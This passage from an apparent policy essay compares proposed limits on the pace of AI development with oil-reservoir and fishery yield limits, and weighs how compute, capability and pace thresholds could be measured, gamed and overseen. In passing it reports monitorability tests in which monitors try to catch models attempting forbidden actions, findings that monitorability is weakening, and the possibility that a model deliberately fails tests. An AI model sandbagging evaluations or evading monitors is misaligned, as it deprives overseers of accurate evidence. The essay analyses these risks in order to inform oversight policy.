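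The AI Futures Project earlier proposed making companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then be funding discoveries that its competitors got for free. However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of the published work, which would make the safety research less relevant to those models and methods. The group therefore suggested starting with a minimum of 5 percent and raising it only if the research proved useful for safety.

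A company could also serve customers and then train on their conversations, or pay another firm to generate training data on that firm's chips. The August proposal would ban both. If the rules held, a cap on computing would be easier to check than a wait that depends on whether a model is "significantly" better, because an auditor could add up the hours of computing. The cap would also apply equally to every leading company, making it harder for a government to use against one it disliked.

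So far, outsiders have not verified any company's figures. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the study midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. It reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

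The share of research work that AI does is easy to confuse with how much it speeds research up. Suppose AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. The project would take 74 percent as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 percent instantly, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. An increase of nine percentage points can therefore make research ten times faster when AI's share is already high, but has little effect when the share is low. The share Claude leads isn't quite the share it does alone, since people may still help with the work it leads.

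A regulator could still use the measure as a warning. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. METR reported in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw signs that it soon could. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks METR's findings make it more urgent to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

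Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow down, and plans to have independent evaluators monitor them. A company currently decides for itself whether Claude is leading a project or only helping, and independent monitoring would address that weakness. Without a common definition, a second company could report the same 26 percent for quite different work.

### Setting the trigger in advance

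IFP proposes that before slowing any automated research, governments identify which kinds are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them after careful analysis. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

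Because the limit is conditional, people who disagree about the future of automated research can both accept it. Those who expect a bottleneck soon can agree to a threshold they think no company will reach, and those who fear an explosion get a rule that applies if one starts. IFP finds reasonable evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous that would be. It argues for waiting because of this uncertainty and because a mistaken slowdown could delay medicines and economic growth.

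But IFP leaves the hardest questions to the future analysis, including what the threshold should be, which activities to cover and where their resources should go. It recommends ways to prepare, including public reporting by companies, technology to verify how they use their chips, and at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would also draw up guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

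People who expect an explosion soon would answer that there may not be time for this. After METR published its estimate, Lifland and colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Before the estimate, even the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. If the new forecast is right, the government would have about a year to finish its analysis, choose a threshold and persuade companies to accept it.

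## Whether any AI measure could do what the oil and fishery numbers did

The maximum efficient rate (MER) and the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) each mark the top of a curve. Producing faster increases the long-run yield of oil or fish up to that point and reduces it beyond. If all producers exceed the limit, they end up with less to sell, so the limit protects the industry. A company that trains an AI model beyond any of the proposed limits gets a more capable model, and nobody has shown that this makes its later models worse.

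### Yield limits and hazard limits

An AI company could still lose by going too fast, if it caused a disaster and governments then shut the industry down. That would give AI something like the oil and fishery curves, but the company would bear only a small part of the loss. Suppose it can earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a model three months sooner, but the rush adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that wipes out the company's $1 trillion value and does $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. The company's expected loss is $10 billion, so it still expects to gain by hurrying. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $210 billion, more than four times the gain from the earlier release.

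The sole owner of an oil reservoir bears the whole cost of any oil left behind, so McDonald expected a single operator to slow down without being told to. A sole developer of AI would have no competitor to race against, but it would still leave the $20 trillion out of its accounts.

Rivalry makes restraint harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that each choose a speed of development, while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. In what the paper calls pacing, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. But racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Better safety research alone may therefore not stop a race between firms that expect each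 other to race.

An AI threshold is closer to the limits that governments put on hazards. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of scientists, recommends that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts of radiation a year, averaged over five years. It assumes that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by about 5 percent per 1,000 millisieverts, so a year at the limit adds a risk of about 1 in 1,000. At 22 millisieverts the added risk is 1.1 in 1,000. Because the risk rises steadily, with no turning point at 20, the commission had to judge how much was tolerable. US nuclear regulators made a similar judgment in setting a goal of no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

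Nuclear plants operate under limits on risk, and fisheries now use them too. ICES, for example, sets a 5 percent limit on the risk to a stock's breeding. But nobody has records for a catastrophe caused by AI comparable to those available in these fields. ICES has decades of surveys from which to estimate its risk, radiation scientists have studied people who received large doses, and reactor engineers know how often pumps and valves fail.

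The size of the possible harm is also in dispute. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) points out that the harm from most engineering is bounded, since even a bridge collapse will not kill a billion people. Leading AI developers, however, discuss scenarios as extreme as human extinction. An accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year would kill an average of one person per decade if it killed 1,000 people, and 800,000 people a year if it killed everyone. A government can't choose a tolerable frequency until it has some idea how many people an accident could kill.

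### The fastest pace that safety can match

The best candidate for an optimum is the fastest pace of AI development at which people's understanding and monitoring of models keep up with what the models can do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a safety range, which safety research extends, and a capability frontier, which AI research as a whole extends. Developers should hold back whenever the frontier is moving past the safety range or is about to.

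This is like the balance in a fishery, where a stock holds steady when the catch equals the surplus. The margin of safety holds steady when the frontier and the range advance at the same speed. Suppose that capability rises by 30 points a year on some common scale, safety methods extend their reach by 20, and the margin is now 10 points. The margin will last a year. Limiting capability growth to 20 points a year would preserve it. But if safety methods gain only 15 points a year, the margin would run out in two years even under that limit, and nobody would notice unless somebody kept measuring the margin.

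There may even be a true peak, a pace of AI development at which safety researchers learn the most before models become dangerous. Amodei thinks slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If researchers learn more from more capable models, a complete halt eventually leaves them with little new to study, while a race leaves them too little time with each model. This relationship between pace and learning is the closest thing AI has to a yield curve. However, the yield is safety knowledge, and most of its value goes to people outside the company that slows down to produce it.

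To find this pace, someone would have to measure:

- how capable models are, on a scale that the best ones don't reach the top of
- the most capable model that existing methods can still oversee, on the same scale
- how quickly safety research raises that level
- how often methods that work on one generation of models fail on the next

Evaluators have started on the second item. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) calls an AI agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught when it does something undesirable. Testers can measure this by telling a model to attempt forbidden actions and counting how many a monitor catches. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which Taylor and colleagues work with, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

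That is already some evidence about the pace. A fishery manager who watches a stock shrink year after year knows that the catch exceeds the surplus, even without knowing the MSY. Similarly, if monitors detect less misbehaviour with each generation of models, oversight is falling behind. But the tests don't show how much slower companies would have to go. Some of the decline may come from how companies train their models, in which case the same training at half the speed would only postpone that part of it.

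The last item on the list is the hardest. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

It is easier to calculate how much time a limit buys than what people would do with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of pacing, includes a formula for when a developer reaches a given milestone:

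(*xK*)<sup>*ε*</sup> × (*e*<sup>*εGt*</sup> − 1) / (*εG*) = a fixed amount for each milestone

Here *K* is the developer's resources at the start, *G* their growth rate, *x* the share that goes to research, *t* the time taken, and *ε* how strongly the speed of research responds to resources. If resources triple every year, *ε* is 0.5, and the developer would otherwise reach the milestone in two years, cutting the research share to a quarter delays the milestone by about 11 months. The paper treats the progress that safety research would make in those 11 months as uncertain, and no formula gives it.

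### Six conditions

A number that is to carry a limit backed by force should meet six conditions:

1. **Common measurement.** Competent teams that measure the same thing get the same result.
2. **A value that stands out.** A model based on evidence explains why the limit belongs at this value and not one ten percent higher.
3. **Independent estimators.** The people who make the estimate don't work for the parties it limits.
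4. **Early warning.** The measure changes while there is still time to avoid irreversible harm.
5. **Resistance to gaming.** A party can't improve its figure much without also reducing the harm.
6. **A prior rule.** The parties settle what each possible result will require before they know the result.

The scores in the table are judgements of the measures as they stood in early December 2026. Adding them up would mean little because the conditions aren't equally important.

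| Measure | Common measurement | Value stands out | Independent estimators | Early warning | Resists gaming | Prior rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MER | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| MSY | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
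| Pretraining loss | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Pace thresholds | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

Compute is the easiest of these measures for different parties to measure in the same way, because anyone with the records can count operations once a law specifies which ones to include. Engineers can read a reservoir's pressure from a gauge but may disagree about what "economically" means in the definition of the maximum efficient rate. Estimates of fish stocks can change a great deal when scientists revise their methods. AISI can run the same simulated network attack test with any model, but each company words its own capability thresholds differently. Comparing models' loss requires testing them on the same text and adjusting for how each company splits it into tokens. Days of waiting and hours of chip time are easy to count, but estimates of how much progress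 has accelerated depend heavily on the method.

Every version of the MSY model has a value that stands out, the peak, although biologists disagree about where it is. Some reservoirs also have one, the rate at which losses begin, but others don't. Among the AI measures, the step from no completed cyberattacks to some is a real change in capability, but nobody has firmly tied it to an amount of harm. Lawmakers chose round powers of ten for compute, and Pachocki extrapolated the window for loss.

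Anterola and colleagues looked for a pace threshold that would fit the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and arrived at progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. Anthropic's own threshold is twice as fast for a year. Both amount to one extra year of progress, since three months at five times the normal speed produces 15 months' worth and a year at double speed produces 24. Neither threshold comes with an explanation of why one extra year is the dangerous amount. By this method, Anthropic's Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the trend over four and a half months. That is well below five times, but it would have exceeded Anthropic's threshold if it had lasted a year.

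**Independent estimators.** Government scientists do most of the work behind ICES's fishery estimates. Offshore oil companies proposed their own MERs, which the regulator approved. AISI and the research organisation METR supply some independent results on AI capability and pace, though METR worked inside Anthropic by invitation and Anthropic redacted much of METR's findings. AI companies calculate their own compute and loss, and outsiders can mostly only guess at those figures.

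**Early warning.** Reservoir pressure usually falls well before most of the oil is stranded. Fish surveys also give warning, but assessments tend to be too optimistic about depleted stocks. A developer knows how much compute a run will take before it starts, although a smaller run may also produce a dangerous model. Kaplan notes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but the forecast leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds later. Capability tests come after training but can come before release. A change of pace can be seen only after the work that caused it, as Anterola and colleagues concede of their own threshold. A waiting period gives evaluators time to look for problems but doesn't identify them.

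**Resistance to gaming.** None of the six measures is rated Yes. Texas operators smuggled oil across the state line, and fishers can misreport their catch. Companies can legally stay under a compute threshold by training more efficiently. A developer can deliberately worsen its model's loss, and a model may intentionally fail what appears to be a test.

Accounting for chips looks more promising. Larsen and Dean argue that basic logging would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that further checks could keep the error to about 6 percent. Under their scheme, companies would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classed as unrelated to capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful work as capability research, because missing some capability research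 does more damage than restricting harmless work. They say the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they accept a more complicated one because the simplest would also restrict safety research.

**Prior rule.** Fishery managers can test a harvest control rule before anyone knows next year's quota, and the compute laws state what a developer must do above the threshold. Texas had a conservation rule for oil but mostly set its limits from buyers' forecasts. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that decisions become more ad hoc without thresholds set in advance. METR found that 8 of 12 company safety policies included conditions for halting development, but a company can reword a threshold after a model arguably crosses it, as Anthropic has shown. Anthropic set the consequences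 of crossing its threshold for the pace of progress in advance, but they are mild and bind no other company. Pachocki proposed a limit on loss but gave no number for it and did not define a milestone for lifting it.

Anterola and colleagues require the baseline to come from a fixed period, a safeguard that any pace threshold would need. If the baseline included recent progress, it would rise with that progress, and a steady acceleration might never trigger the threshold.

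### Good science or a trusted procedure

The MER has only one Yes, yet conservation engineering gave Texas a lawful basis for limiting oil production for about forty years. The US Supreme Court deferred to the state commission even though it acknowledged that the experts' figures were close to guesswork. This suggests that a trusted procedure may matter more to a limit than good science does.

Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) supports that view. British actuaries, whose profession was well regarded, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed formula could replace skilled judgment of an insurance company's health. The US Army Corps of Engineers, under attack from railways, utilities and rival agencies, developed ever more detailed rules for counting costs and benefits. In both cases, how much the experts calculated depended more on who was scrutinizing them than on how well they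 understood their subject.

Like the actuaries, AI companies currently ask for the freedom to use their own judgement. They decide whether a model gives "significant" help with a weapon and ask the public to accept their decision. Pachocki hopes that publishing OpenAI's loss figures will help build "a shared scientific basis for future pacing efforts". On Porter's account, experts offer this kind of shared basis when people no longer accept their word alone.

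Weinberg explains why better science might not come in time. In a 1972 essay on trans-science, his term for factual questions that science can't answer, he considered whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Settling that by direct experiment would take about 8 billion mice. He suggested that measuring how often reactors have catastrophic accidents might require building a thousand of them and running them for 10,000 years.

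Much of AI risk is trans-scientific too. Anterola and colleagues found that, for a sophisticated biological attack, researchers cannot observe the number of attempts, the chance of success or the number of deaths. Experts can refine their guesses but have no past attacks to check them against. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues judged that modelling the routes to harm isn't currently feasible at all.

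Radiation limits are good evidence that a procedure can still be enough. Nobody has run the experiment that would need 8 billion mice, yet most governments follow the international commission's recommendations. But a procedure can fail even after the parties have accepted it, as it did when OPEC+ members disputed their consultants' figures and when the countries that fish for mackerel exceeded the catch recommended in the advice they had requested.

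The difference probably arises because a dose limit is the same for every nuclear plant and costs most of them little, whereas a quota determines how much money each country makes. An AI limit would fall between these cases. It could be the same for every company, but it would stop the leader first and let its rivals catch up.

People are also more likely to keep trusting a procedure that can correct its mistakes, as a fixed-share fishing rule does by lowering the catch when a stock shrinks. Tests of AI monitoring could provide similar feedback, because testers know what misbehaviour they planted and can count how much the monitor missed. Estimates of the yearly chance of extinction cannot provide it, because the only observation that would correct them, extinction itself, would come too late. This is a reason to base a limit on how well oversight works, even if that is a cruder guide to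 the ultimate danger.

Somebody still has to decide how many misses are acceptable. Weinberg thought that scientists should make clear where science ends and that the public should help decide the rest. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a critique of how armed forces adopt AI, objects that AI technologists have taken over decisions about tolerable risk that belong to legislatures and governing bodies. The same objection applies to a threshold a company sets for its own models.

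### Bodies that could make the estimates

ICES, an intergovernmental council founded in 1902, has 20 member countries. National laboratories send research ships to count fish, working groups combine the results with catch records to assess the stocks, and other scientists review the assessments. A committee with a member from each country then approves the advice, and governments decide what to do with it. Two features would be hard to copy for AI. ICES gets much of its data without asking the fishing industry, and countries with opposing interests in the fish share control of the council.

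AISI already gives public advice to ministers. It wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and the next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute found evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models is speeding up development, but said it was "highly uncertain" how far this will go. Like ICES, AISI does its own testing and admits what it doesn't know. But it belongs to a department of one government, and it depends on companies for early access to models.

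Its American counterpart started from a weaker position because it couldn't pay its own experts, which makes it hard to contradict companies worth a trillion dollars. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a former member of the US AI Safety Institute said that Congress never authorised or funded it. The Commerce Department paid for a very small staff out of leftover money, and the speaker was on loan from Stanford University.

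The International AI Safety Report has the broad membership that a national institute lacks. About 30 countries nominate advisers to it, and independent experts write it. But it summarises existing research, runs no tests of its own and recommends no limits, so it is closer to a scientific review than to an annual catch recommendation. It also depends largely on published evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

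Evaluators who work inside companies can get that evidence. Amodei wants every leading developer to give them employee-like access, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. However, a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas METR was at Anthropic with the company's permission. In a September 2026 letter, New York state lawmakers asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). They presented it as a stopgap, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

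Standards bodies could help with a different task, defining how everyone measures. The US standards institute NIST and the international bodies ISO and IEC have published guidance on AI risk in which thresholds play a key role, but Schuett and colleagues found that it was still unclear which thresholds were appropriate or how to set them. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) warned that efforts to standardise audits were largely national and likely to overlap.

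The nearest thing to an ICES for AI would combine a standards body to write the tests, institutes from several countries to run them on every leading model, and a joint committee to publish the results. Governments would have to give the institutes a legal right to test models, because an institute can't get access to an unreleased model on its own the way a research ship can sample fish.

### Achiam's charge

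In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's mission alignment team, accused AI safety researchers of failing to produce usable standards. An obvious reply is that compute thresholds are a standard, and that governments on both sides of the Atlantic have used them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article linked in the exchange, defended them as the best available way to reduce the burden of AI regulation.

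The reply shows that researchers helped produce something lawmakers could use, but not that they produced a number that marks where danger begins. On that point, Achiam's charge is fair. Members of the safety community had noticed the weakness themselves. A commenter on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, a forum post about transformative AI, agreed that safety experts should take part in standards bodies but worried about how much of researchers' time this would take. The commenter suggested that leading AI companies employ dedicated staff for it, as other large firms do.

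Companies also hold much of the evidence that a better standard would need. Anterola and colleagues could not set a minimum threshold for biological weapons, partly because the most relevant trials, which measure how much a model helps people through the whole process, came only from Anthropic and outsiders could not replicate them. Researchers can fairly be blamed for not agreeing on a test, but they cannot calibrate one against results that OpenAI and its competitors keep private.
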